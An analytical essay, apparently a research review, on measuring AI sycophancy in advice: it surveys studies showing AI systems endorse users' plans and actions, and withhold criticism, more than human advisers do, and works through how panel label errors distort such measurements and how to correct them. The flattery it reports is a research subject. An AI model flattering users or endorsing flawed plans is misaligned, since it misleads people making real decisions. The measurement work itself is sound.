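Cheng and colleagues directly compared AI systems' advice to users with ordinary people's answers. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, the AI systems endorsed the user's action 48% more than human advisers did on general requests for advice. The human rate was 39%. The 2025 preprint had reported a difference of 47%.

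That 48% is probably a difference in percentage points, which would mean that the AI systems endorsed about 87% of the actions. If it were a relative increase, they would have endorsed 58%. The researchers' chart shows differences from the human rate, and their headline figure of 49% matches the average of their results on three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47). In one of those sets the human rate was zero, so a relative increase would be impossible to calculate.

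Even 87% would not mean that AI systems say yes to nearly everyone, because Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly endorsed the action or clearly didn't. For the typical AI system, that left 885 of the 3,027 requests. The calculation excludes replies like "it depends on your savings", although that may be the best answer to a question about opening a café.

The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. Cheng and colleagues say that they were not trying to define how an AI system should behave, and that these answers probably reflect American norms. A columnist who answers family questions well may know nothing about commercial leases.

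*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from an overlapping team, tested 11 AI systems for subtler behaviour. The systems offered emotional validation in 72% of replies to general requests for advice, compared with 22% of human answers. They avoided giving direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% of human answers, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

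These behaviours all differ from endorsing a plan. An adviser can say "it's understandable that you want to leave your job" and then explain why the café would fail. A reply without direct guidance may contain no verdict. Accepting the framing comes closest to endorsement. If a woman asks which espresso machine to buy for a café she can't afford, an adviser who only compares machines is treating the decision to open it as already made.

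*ELEPHANT* also includes a test that depends less on whose norms are right. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which the crowd had sided with the person posting, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. On average, the AI systems told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. An adviser with firm but unusual morals would side with one person or the other, so moral disagreement with the crowd can't easily explain this result.

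The same method works less well for plans. Suppose one woman leans towards opening a café and another, in the same circumstances, leans towards keeping her job. An adviser who supports both may be flattering them, but both choices could also be reasonable.

More recent models still praise too much in some settings. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), human annotators found excessive praise in 17.0% of replies from GPT-5.4 and 18.6% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from zero on economics exam questions to 49.6% on moral reasoning. Like a moral question, a café plan has no answer key, so the rate for such plans may be closer to the higher figure, but the comparison did not include plans.

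Tests that begin with an empty conversation may also understate the problem. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and used them to give AI systems a profile of each person. With the profile, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. A planner who has discussed her café with an AI system for weeks might therefore get a more favorable answer than a researcher who pastes in her plan once.

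None of these studies of advice uses expert labels, and neither does Anthropic's study of Claude. They are good evidence that AI systems affirm users more than other people do, but they can't show how many of the extra endorsements are mistakes.

### The same case as the user's own and as a stranger's

Comparing an AI system's replies to the same case, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, doesn't require deciding whose verdict is right. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, with 200 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For the stranger's version, they asked seven AI systems to comment on "the narrator's" actions, using five different wordings, and took the majority verdict. For the user's version, they sent the post as an ordinary message. The table shows three of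 the seven systems. The first two columns give the share of posts in which the reply did not say or imply that the writer was wrong, and the second is calculated from the rates at which the verdicts changed.

| AI system | Not wrong, as a stranger's post | Not wrong, as the user's own post | Criticisms of strangers withheld from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 32% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 56.5% | 40.6% |
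| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.5% | 52.5% | 46.3% |

Claude changed its verdict least often and Llama most often, and nearly all the changes favoured the user. Telling the AI systems about the user's emotional state increased the effect for most of the seven. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was 17 to 25 percentage points.

Li and colleagues argue that this is a better test of sycophancy than a comparison with people, because an AI system may disagree with a crowd about morality without trying to please anyone. That is a fair criticism of the crowd studies, but their own two versions differ in more than ownership. Only the stranger's version includes a request for an evaluation, so some replies to the user's version may have left out criticism because the user hadn't asked for it. The researchers also found that AI systems often avoided taking a position instead of openly siding with the user, which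 is a failure if the plan involves a bad lease but isn't the same as telling the planner to sign it.

The comparison also can't show which verdict is correct. Claude found fault with 94% of the strangers. If half of them had behaved reasonably, its gentler replies to users would be more accurate than its verdicts on strangers.

An AI system may have a good reason to change its answer when it learns what the user thinks. If the woman believes that her café will succeed, her belief is some evidence that it will, since she knows the street. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *BASIL* by adding a third version. They ask for a probability with no opinion given, then with an opinion from an unnamed person, and then with the same opinion from the user. Suppose an AI system puts the chance that a café plan is sound at 40% with no opinion, 46% when an unnamed person likes it and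 58% when the user does. The first six points could be a reasonable response to evidence, and the other 12 depend on whose opinion it is.

Atwell and colleagues found such an extra shift towards the user in judgments about morality, cultural norms and how conversations would end. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a similar pattern for questions of fact, where AI systems agreed with a wrong opinion more often when it began "I believe" than when it began "They believe". But a user may know things about a plan that a stranger doesn't, so even the extra 12 points may not be sycophancy.

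Researchers could combine this method with expert labels. They would ask "Should she go ahead?" about half of the plans and "Should I go ahead?" about the other half, then swap the halves in fresh conversations. If the AI system endorsed 35% of the plans the panel had labeled flawed when they were presented as a stranger's, and 50% when they were presented as the user's own, ownership would account for 15 percentage points. The other 35 points would come from poor judgment, general leniency or mistakes in the panel's labels.

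### Do people follow the flattery?

An AI system that endorses too many plans does harm only if its replies affect what people do. In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot's replies can affect people's attitudes. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to make amends.

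Both groups had talked to an AI system, so this experiment doesn't show whether ordinary AI advice is worse than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested that by giving 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

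The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Yet people who talked to it ended up further from their initial leanings than people who decided alone. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

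Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot raised enough useful points that people had overlooked to outweigh its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, it reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, 77% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as without a chatbot. The added sycophancy therefore mostly cancelled the benefit of the advice, but did not push people further towards their original view.

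Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. The figure was similar for senior and junior researchers and across fields. Only six predicted what the experiment found, that the chatbot would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against that effect.

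The experiment shows that an agreeable adviser can still improve decisions, so a high endorsement rate doesn't prove that people are making worse ones. For example, if an AI system tells a woman to go ahead with her café but also mentions that she can't end the lease early, she may renegotiate the lease before she signs.

The study doesn't show that endorsing flawed plans is harmless. Participants had formed their leanings only a few minutes earlier, and most of the decisions involved little or no money. Someone who has wanted to open a café for ten years may listen mainly for approval. Moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement either, since a person might be talked out of a sound plan. The researchers could check for better decisions only in the tasks with correct answers, and judging a café plan isn't such a task.

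In their results, the share of supporting arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on choices better than its agreeableness did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This suggests that researchers who have a panel's written objections could record how many of them the AI system raises, in addition to its verdict. Two AI systems might each endorse half of the flawed plans, but if only one of them mentions a dangerous lease, that one gives the planner a chance to fix her plan.

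## How do wrong labels change an AI system's measured endorsement?

By the earlier estimate, which is based on how rarely startup investors agree, a panel of four would mislabel about 23 of 100 café plans, calling some sound plans flawed and some flawed plans sound. For most measures, these two kinds of error don't cancel out. They usually make an AI system with good judgement look more sycophantic than it is, but they hide excess endorsement when the system makes the same mistakes as the panel.

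### Two mixed piles

Suppose researchers sort the plans into two piles by panel label. If the panel makes mistakes, the "flawed" pile contains some sound plans and the "sound" pile contains some flawed ones. Let *p* be the share of the "flawed" pile that really is flawed, and *q* the share of the "sound" pile that really is sound. The AI system's true endorsement rates are eF on flawed plans and eS on sound ones. The researchers can measure only its endorsement rates on the two piles, mF and mS.

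Assume for now that the panel's mistakes have nothing to do with the AI system's verdicts. Among sound plans, the system endorses the mislabelled ones as often as the others, and the same is true among flawed plans. It then endorses a share *p* of the "flawed" pile at the rate eF and the rest at the rate eS, so

mF = *p*·eF + (1 − *p*)·eS

mS = *q*·eS + (1 − *q*)·eF

An AI system that endorses 50% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones would, with *p* and *q* both at 0.77, measure 59% on the "flawed" pile and 81% on the "sound" pile. Each rate has moved towards the other. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows by how much:

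mS − mF = *q*·eS + (1 − *q*)·eF − *p*·eF − (1 − *p*)·eS = (*p* + *q* − 1)(eS − eF)

The difference eS − eF is how much more often the system endorses sound plans than flawed ones, so it measures how well the system tells them apart. Wrong labels multiply this difference by *p* + *q* − 1, which is 1 when every label is correct. If the panel tosses a coin for each label, both piles contain the same mixture of plans, so the multiplier is 0 and every AI system seems unable to tell good plans from bad. In the example, the multiplier is 0.54, so a true difference of 40 percentage points is measured as 22.

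These equations are well known in machine learning. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) calls this setup a mutual contamination model, because each pile contains some items that belong in the other.

### Good advice that counts as bad

Wrong labels inflate an AI system's measured endorsement of flawed plans by (1 − *p*)(eS − eF), where *p* is the share of plans labelled flawed that really are flawed, and eS and eF are the rates at which the system endorses sound and flawed plans. The inflation is therefore largest for the systems with the best judgement. If *p* is 0.77, a perfect adviser that endorses every sound plan and no flawed one appears to endorse 23% of flawed plans, because 23% of the plans labelled flawed are sound. A system that endorses half of all plans at random has a measured rate of 50% with any labels, because it endorses sound and flawed plans equally often.

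A panel can be right about most plans and still have a low *p*. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 medical cases, of which 10% had a disease. In one version, the AI system that labelled the cases never missed the disease but wrongly reported it in 10% of healthy people. It was right 91% of the time, yet it labelled 1,000 sick people and 900 healthy ones as sick. Measured against those labels, a diagnostic system that made no mistakes at all would appear to detect only 53% of the disease. (The paper's abstract says the labeller was right about 95% of healthy people, but its results and the arithmetic require 90%.)

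When few plans are flawed, a panel's mistakes can inflate an AI system's measured endorsement of flawed plans. If 10 of 100 plans are flawed, and a panel rejects all 10 along with nine of the 90 sound ones, then nine of the 19 plans labeled flawed are sound. An AI system that endorsed every sound plan and no flawed ones would appear to endorse 47% of flawed plans.

Inflation of this kind once made a useful medical test look useless. In *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010) re-examined data on 320 patients with suspected melioidosis, a dangerous bacterial infection, at a Thai hospital. Doctors normally confirm the infection by culture, which means growing the bacteria from a sample. Of the patients without a positive culture, 27% tested positive on a blood test called ELISA, so the test seemed to raise too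 many false alarms to be worth using.

The researchers then used a statistical model that assumes any test can be wrong and estimates error rates from the pattern of results across five tests. It estimated that cultures detect only 60% of infections and that ELISA gives a false positive in only 2% of uninfected people, so most of the apparent false positives came from patients who were infected. Putting the model's estimates into the equation for mF, with a positive ELISA in place of an endorsement, gives 30%, close to the 27% observed.

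The model assumes, among other things, that a positive culture is never wrong. But the medical records also suggest that cultures missed many infections. Scans showed abscesses typical of melioidosis in 33 patients whose cultures had not confirmed it.

Faulty answer keys have also made strong AI systems look mediocre. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 61% on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 physics questions. After experts repaired 29 questions and removed one, it averaged 87%.

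Published measures of sycophancy may also be inflated. Cheng and colleagues used the ELEPHANT benchmark to test AI systems on cases in which a Reddit crowd had blamed someone. The systems sided with that person in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65% depending on the system. Whenever the crowd had blamed someone unfairly, a system that defended them was counted as sycophantic.

### When the better system looks worse

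Because wrong labels penalise good judgement most, they can reverse a comparison. Suppose *p* and *q* are again 0.77.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate on flawed plans | 20% | 30% |
| True rate on sound plans | 95% | 50% |
| Measured rate on the "flawed" pile | 37% | 35% |
| Measured rate on the "sound" pile | 78% | 45% |

System A endorses fewer flawed plans and more sound ones than system B, so it is the better adviser in both respects. But A also endorses nearly all of the sound plans that the panel wrongly labelled "flawed", while B endorses only half of them. Researchers who reported only the endorsement rate on plans labelled "flawed" would therefore call A slightly more sycophantic than B. That rate ranks the two systems correctly if *p* is above 0.82, a threshold that a panel of twelve investors, with about 15% of its labels wrong, would narrowly exceed.

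The difference mS − mF ranks the two systems correctly even with the smaller panel. Both systems have the same multiplier, so A's difference shrinks from 75 points to about 40, and B's from 20 to about 11. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with the general result. If researchers choose a classifier by its average error rate across the two classes, they make the same choice with some labels wrong as with all labels correct. The labels must be better than chance, and the mistakes must be unrelated to the classifiers' verdicts.

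Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Correcting the labels in two image collections did not change the ranking of AI models. But they calculated that on one of these, ImageNet, a small model would overtake a larger one if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

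Later results are mixed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines images chosen because AI models had failed on them. Correcting the labels raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5% under one scoring method, but the ranking of models changed little (a correlation of 0.90 with the original). By contrast, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between the original and corrected rankings of AI systems that turn questions into database queries. A panel that mislabels 23% of plans has a far higher error rate than Northcutt and colleagues found in their test sets, so rankings based on its labels may not hold after correction.

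### The overall gap

Researchers can count the AI system's endorsements without labels, so label errors affect the overall gap only by changing the share of plans that the panel calls sound. Suppose a panel correctly judges 80% of sound plans and 80% of flawed plans.

| Out of 100 plans | 20 are sound | 80 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans the panel labels sound | 16 | 64 |
| Flawed plans the panel labels sound | 16 | 4 |
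| All plans the panel labels sound | 32 | 68 |
| Plans the AI system endorses | 50 | 80 |
| True gap | 30 points | 0 points |
| Measured gap | 18 points | 12 points |

When most plans are flawed, the panel has more chances to pass a bad plan than to reject a good one. It therefore overestimates the share of sound plans, which makes the AI system's excess endorsement look smaller than it is. When most plans are sound, the panel underestimates their share, and a system that endorses the right number of plans seems to endorse too many. When half of the plans are sound, the two kinds of mistake cancel and the measured excess is correct.

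*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for this error in a study of people who check AI systems' answers. Applied to plans, with *s* as the true share of sound plans, *a* as the share of flawed plans the panel passes and *b* as the share of sound plans it rejects, the formula is

panel's share − true share = *a*(1 − *s*) − *b*·*s*

In the first column of the table, the gap is 12 points too small because 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. The error can be very large for rare classes. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated a class that included 1% of cases, and labels with an 18% error rate made it look more than 18 times as common as it was.

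If two AI systems judge the same plans, label errors can't change how they compare on the gap, because researchers subtract the same panel share from each system's endorsement rate.

The gap between an AI system's endorsement rate and the panel's share of sound plans is meaningless if researchers fix that share in advance. If they label the better-scoring half of the plans "sound", an AI system that endorses 70% of plans has a gap of 20 points whether the plans are excellent or terrible. Researchers need a cutoff based on quality, such as a maximum probability that a plan contains a serious error.

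### Harsh and lenient panels

A panel may mislabel sound plans more often than flawed ones, or the reverse. For example, suppose an AI system reviews 50 flawed and 50 sound plans and endorses 50% of the flawed ones and 90% of the sound ones, or 70 plans in all. A harsh panel correctly labels 45 of the flawed plans but only 30 of the sound ones, while a lenient panel correctly labels 45 of the sound plans but only 30 of the flawed ones.

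| | Plans labelled sound | Gap | Rate on the "flawed" pile | Rate on the "sound" pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 50 | 20 points | 50% | 90% |
| Harsh panel | 35 | 35 points | 62% | 84% |
| Lenient panel | 65 | 5 points | 56% | 78% |

The harsh panel makes the AI system look more sycophantic on both usual measures. With the lenient panel, the gap nearly disappears, and researchers who reported only that gap would conclude that the system endorses about the right number of plans. The system's measured endorsement rate on plans labeled "flawed" is still too high, because even the lenient panel rejects five sound plans.

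The question on the form can make a panel's labels too harsh. If researchers had treated the MIT mentors' rare offers of help as labels of plan quality, almost any adviser would have seemed far too generous. Experts who think they are giving feedback to a nervous beginner may instead rate plans too leniently.

### When the panel and the AI system make the same mistakes

So far, the panel's mistakes have been unrelated to the AI system's verdicts. Now suppose that a panel reads 100 flawed plans and mistakenly passes 30 of them. The AI system endorses 27 of those 30 and 21 of the other 70, so it endorses 48% of the flawed plans. But the researchers count only the 70 plans that the panel labeled flawed, so they measure a rate of 21 out of 70, or 30%. They treat the other 27 endorsements as good advice because the panel passed those plans.

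If the researchers also have 100 sound plans, all correctly labelled, and the system endorses 90 of them, its measured endorsement of the "sound" pile is 90% (117 of 130, since the pile also contains 30 mislabelled flawed plans). The measured difference between the piles, mS − mF, is 60 points, although the true difference is 42. Labelling mistakes unrelated to the system's own mistakes can only shrink the difference, but mistakes the panel and the system share can enlarge it, so mS − mF is no longer a safe way to rank systems.

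The effect depends on how often the system and the panel are wrong about the same plans. In every case, the system endorses 48 flawed plans and the panel misses 30. If the system had endorsed all 30 of the plans the panel missed, only its other 18 bad endorsements would count, and its measured rate would be 26% (18 of 70). If it had endorsed none of the 30, the rate would be 69% (48 of 70). Chavoshi and colleagues calculated similar limits for medical labels. In one example, a system that detects 80% of disease could appear to detect anything from 62% to 82%.

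Foody simulated a classifier that was right 80% of the time, tested against labels that were 90% accurate. It appeared to be right 74% of the time when its errors were unrelated to the labels' errors, and 90% of the time when it shared all of the labels' errors. In another simulation, 30% of the labels were wrong, and a classifier no better than a coin toss shared those errors. It scored up to 0.65 on a scale where a coin toss should score 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

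### Why they might be fooled by the same plans

The simplest reason a panel and an AI system miss the same flaw is that they read the same document. If a planner leaves out the clause in her lease that makes her personally liable for ten years' rent, neither the panel nor the AI system can see it. The plan is still flawed, because she could have found the clause by reading her lease.

Dentistry has a close parallel. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the labels came from people who had read the same images as the AI system. Much of this disease doesn't show on ordinary X-rays, so the reader and the system can miss the same cases. One commercial product detected 92% of cases when the labels came from readers of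 the same X-rays. In another study, where specialists had labeled the cases from three-dimensional scans, products from the same family detected 48%. These two studies also differed in size and in their patients, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that hiding the AI system's answers from the readers doesn't solve this problem, because their shared errors come from the image. For a café plan, the equivalent of a better scan would be the lease or a visit to the street.

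The panel and the AI system may also respond to the same features of a plan. Confident prose can sway experts, and an AI system may have learned its standards from people who are swayed by it too. Cheng and colleagues found that the human preference datasets used to train AI systems reward sycophantic behaviour. Northcutt and colleagues similarly found that larger image models reproduced systematic errors in the labels more than smaller ones did.

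If experts get help from a chatbot, the overlap could be greater still. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 AI models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of models less accurate than that model.

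Even without a common bias, a panel and an AI system will make some of the same mistakes on difficult cases. A sound plan that a panel rejects is usually close to the cutoff, and an AI system is less likely to endorse it than an obviously good one. If system A in the earlier table endorsed only 75% of the sound plans in the "flawed" pile, instead of 95%, its measured endorsement rate for that pile would be 33%, and it would no longer look worse than B. The equations for mF and mS therefore probably overstate the inflation for real AI systems.

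A study of knee X-rays shows how much such borderline cases can matter. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 school students look for arthritis in 50 images from a public collection, with and without help from an AI system trained on that collection's labels. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help, a statistically significant gain. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees placed 23 of the images in an uncertain middle grade. On the other 27, measured against the panel's labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

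Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 uncertain images, where the AI system nudged students towards the collection's labels. The gain was also no longer significant when the researchers kept those images and counted them either all as healthy or all as arthritic. A conclusion about an AI system can therefore depend on which experts supply the labels. These results don't prove the new panel right, since its members agreed only slightly on the exact grade (a kappa of 0.18).

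An AI system is unlikely to share some of a panel's mistakes. If an expert calls the nurse's plan flawed because he dislikes novels, or misreads a figure late in the evening, there is little reason to expect an AI system to do the same. Their mistakes also overlap little when the AI system misses something that experts reliably notice, such as an unusual clause in a lease.

The difference matters most when researchers compare AI systems. Suppose another system also endorses 48 of the 100 flawed plans, but is no more likely to endorse the ones that fooled the panel. Its measured endorsement would be about 48%, compared with 30% for the first system, although both give equally bad advice. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference usually distorted the difference between two medical tests only a little,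 but distorted it strongly when one test shared the reference's errors and the other didn't.

Researchers who suspect that some labels are wrong often start by rechecking the cases where the AI system and the panel disagree, which finds only some of the errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 46 such disagreements, many of which were caused by annotators' mistakes. Crediting the AI systems for these would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the researchers called that conclusion premature because nobody had checked the cases where the AI systems and the annotators agreed. In the café example, rechecking disagreements would cover the 21 endorsements that the panel opposed but miss the 27 bad endorsements that the panel shared.

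### The direction of each bias

The table applies when the AI system endorses sound plans more often than flawed ones and the panel's labels are better than chance. "Unrelated" means unrelated to the AI system's verdicts on plans of the same true quality.

| Error in the labels | Rate on "flawed" plans | Difference between the two piles | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans labelled flawed, unrelated | too high | too small | too large |
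| Flawed plans labelled sound, unrelated | correct | too small | too small |
| Both errors at equal rates, unrelated | too high | too small | too small if most plans are flawed, too large if most are sound |
| Flawed plans that fool both the panel and the AI system | too low | often too large | too small |
| Sound plans that both the panel and the AI system reject | too low | too large | too large |
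| Flawed plans that fool the panel but not the AI system | too high | too small | too small |

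## How can a measured endorsement rate be corrected for wrong labels?

Researchers who know how often a panel's labels are wrong can work backwards from the measured endorsement rates to the true ones. As before, *p* and *q* are the shares of the "flawed" and "sound" piles that are labelled correctly, and mF and mS are the AI system's endorsement rates on those piles. If the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the AI system's verdicts, researchers can solve the earlier equations for eF and eS, the true rates on flawed and sound plans:

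eF = (*q*·mF − (1 − *p*)·mS) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

eS = (*p*·mS − (1 − *q*)·mF) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

Suppose a panel sorts 200 café plans into two piles of 100, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7. An AI system endorses 55 of the plans labelled flawed and 75 of those labelled sound. Then

eF = (0.7 × 0.55 − 0.2 × 0.75) / 0.5 = 0.47

eS = (0.8 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.55) / 0.5 = 0.87

Correcting for wrong labels lowers the system's endorsement rate for flawed plans and doubles the gap between its rates for sound and flawed plans, from 20 to 40 percentage points.

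The correction also magnifies chance variation, because it divides by *p* + *q* − 1. The table shows the 95% margin of error for eF when the true rates are still 47% and 87% and each pile has 100 plans.

| *p* | *q* | *p* + *q* − 1 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ±10 points |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | ±11 points |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | ±14 points |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | ±18 points |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | ±34 points |
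| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 | ±66 points |

In the last row the interval covers every possible rate, so the researchers might as well not have run the test.

These margins leave out any error in *p* and *q*. If the researchers had estimated *p* and *q* by checking 50 plans from each pile of a similar batch, the margin in the café example would grow from 14 points to 16, giving an interval from 31% to 63%. An error in *p* changes the corrected rate more than an equal error in *q*. Lowering *p* by 0.05 moves the corrected rate from 47% to 44%, while lowering *q* by the same amount moves it to 46%.

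### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists have used a closely related correction since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a panel, the catch rate is the share of flawed plans that it labels flawed, and the pass rate is the share of sound plans that it labels sound. Their formula then becomes

true share flawed = (share labelled flawed + pass rate − 1) / (catch rate + pass rate − 1)

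The café panel labelled 80 of the 110 flawed plans as flawed (73%) and 70 of the 90 sound plans as sound (78%). It labelled half of all the plans as flawed, and the formula corrects that share to 55%. The AI system endorsed 65% of the plans, so the correction also widens the gap between its endorsement rate and the share of sound plans, from 15 points (65% against 50%) to 20 points (65% against 45%).

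*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and was negative for 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, less than half of the raw figure, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty arises because the 96.9% was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

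The catch rate and pass rate describe the panel, but *p* and *q* also depend on what share of the plans are flawed. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formulas for medical tests. If a panel catches 80% of flawed plans and passes 80% of sound ones, *p* and *q* are both 0.8 when half of the plans are flawed. When only a fifth are flawed, *p* drops to 0.5 and *q* rises to 0.94. Using the old values for the new batch would put our AI system's endorsement rate for flawed plans at 61% instead of the correct 47%.

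They can avoid this by using the pass rate, *t*, and the share of plans that the panel labels flawed, *L*:

eF = (*t*·*L*·mF − (1 − *t*)(1 − *L*)·mS) / (*t*·*L* − (1 − *t*)(1 − *L*))

This gives 47% for either batch. The formula no longer includes the catch rate. If the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the AI system's verdicts, the flawed plans the panel catches are a fair sample of all flawed plans, and only the sound plans it wrongly rejects distort the measured rate. The pass rate can still change if a new batch contains more borderline plans.

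### Planting known flaws

The correction formulas are easy, but the panel's error rates are hard to find without knowing which plans are really flawed. One way to estimate them is to add flaws to some plans on purpose, such as entering a café's monthly rent as its yearly rent or including wine sales without a licence. Researchers could then mix the altered plans in with the others and count how many the panel catches.

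*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) studied 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* who read papers with deliberate errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, and short training barely helped.

Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 AI systems reviewed code that describes computer chips. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. The real bugs, most of which other AI systems had made by accident, were in code written to look right, whereas each planted bug changed a single symbol.

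The wording can also give a planted flaw away. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to insert 1,164 contradictions into research papers. Human raters checked 50 of them and found that 34% of those did not fit the neighbouring sentences. AI reviewers caught fewer contradictions the further these were from a paper's main claims. *FLAWS* (2025) found that errors planted by GPT-5 were generally harder to identify than those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A 90% catch rate on one set of planted flaws therefore may not apply to the mistakes people make in their own plans.

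Correcting with an inflated catch rate can give a worse estimate than not correcting at all. Suppose that half of 100 plans are flawed, and that the panel passes 80% of sound plans and catches 70% of natural flaws but 90% of planted ones. It labels 45 plans flawed. If the researchers use the 90% catch rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula, they estimate that 36% of the plans are flawed, when the true figure is 50%. An AI system that endorses 67 of the plans endorses 17 more than are actually sound. Researchers would estimate this excess as 12 plans from the panel's raw labels, but as only 3 after the correction.

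Planting flaws also can't correct the endorsement rate on flawed plans, because that rate depends on the pass rate, the share of sound plans that the panel passes. A panel that rejected everything would catch every planted flaw. Mahmud's AI reviewers erred in this direction, rejecting correct designs 5.5 times as often as they missed bugs. Researchers therefore need some plans they know are sound. Specialists could check the lease, permits and figures of a few ordinary plans and repair every fault, and researchers could then count how many the panel rejects. The panel may pass these repaired plans more readily than ordinary sound ones, so the measured pass rate will probably be too high.

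Researchers should count a planted flaw as caught only if an expert identifies it in a written objection. In Mahmud's study, the AI model Llama 3.3 70B labeled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them.

### Rechecking a random sample

A more direct method is to have a larger, slower panel recheck some of the plans. These experts might read the actual lease, visit the street and discuss each plan for an hour. They can't do that for 1,000 plans, but they could for 200 picked at random. Researchers can then combine the careful labels with the cheap ones by prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The idea is to take the average of the cheap labels and adjust it by their average error in the rechecked sample:

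estimate = *λ* × (average cheap label, other plans) + average of (careful label − *λ* × cheap label), rechecked plans

Here *λ* sets the weight of the cheap labels, which have no effect when *λ* = 0. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even when the cheap labels are biased.

Suppose the usual panel has labelled all 1,000 plans and the careful panel has rechecked 200.

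| | Other 800 plans, usual panel | 200 rechecked plans, usual panel | 200 rechecked plans, careful panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled flawed | 400 | 100 | 110 |
| Labelled flawed, and the AI system endorses | 220 | 55 | 52 |

With *λ* = 1, the share of flawed plans is 400/800 + (110 − 100)/200 = 55%. The share of plans that are both flawed and endorsed is 220/800 + (52 − 55)/200 = 26%. The endorsement rate on flawed plans is therefore 26/55, or 47%.

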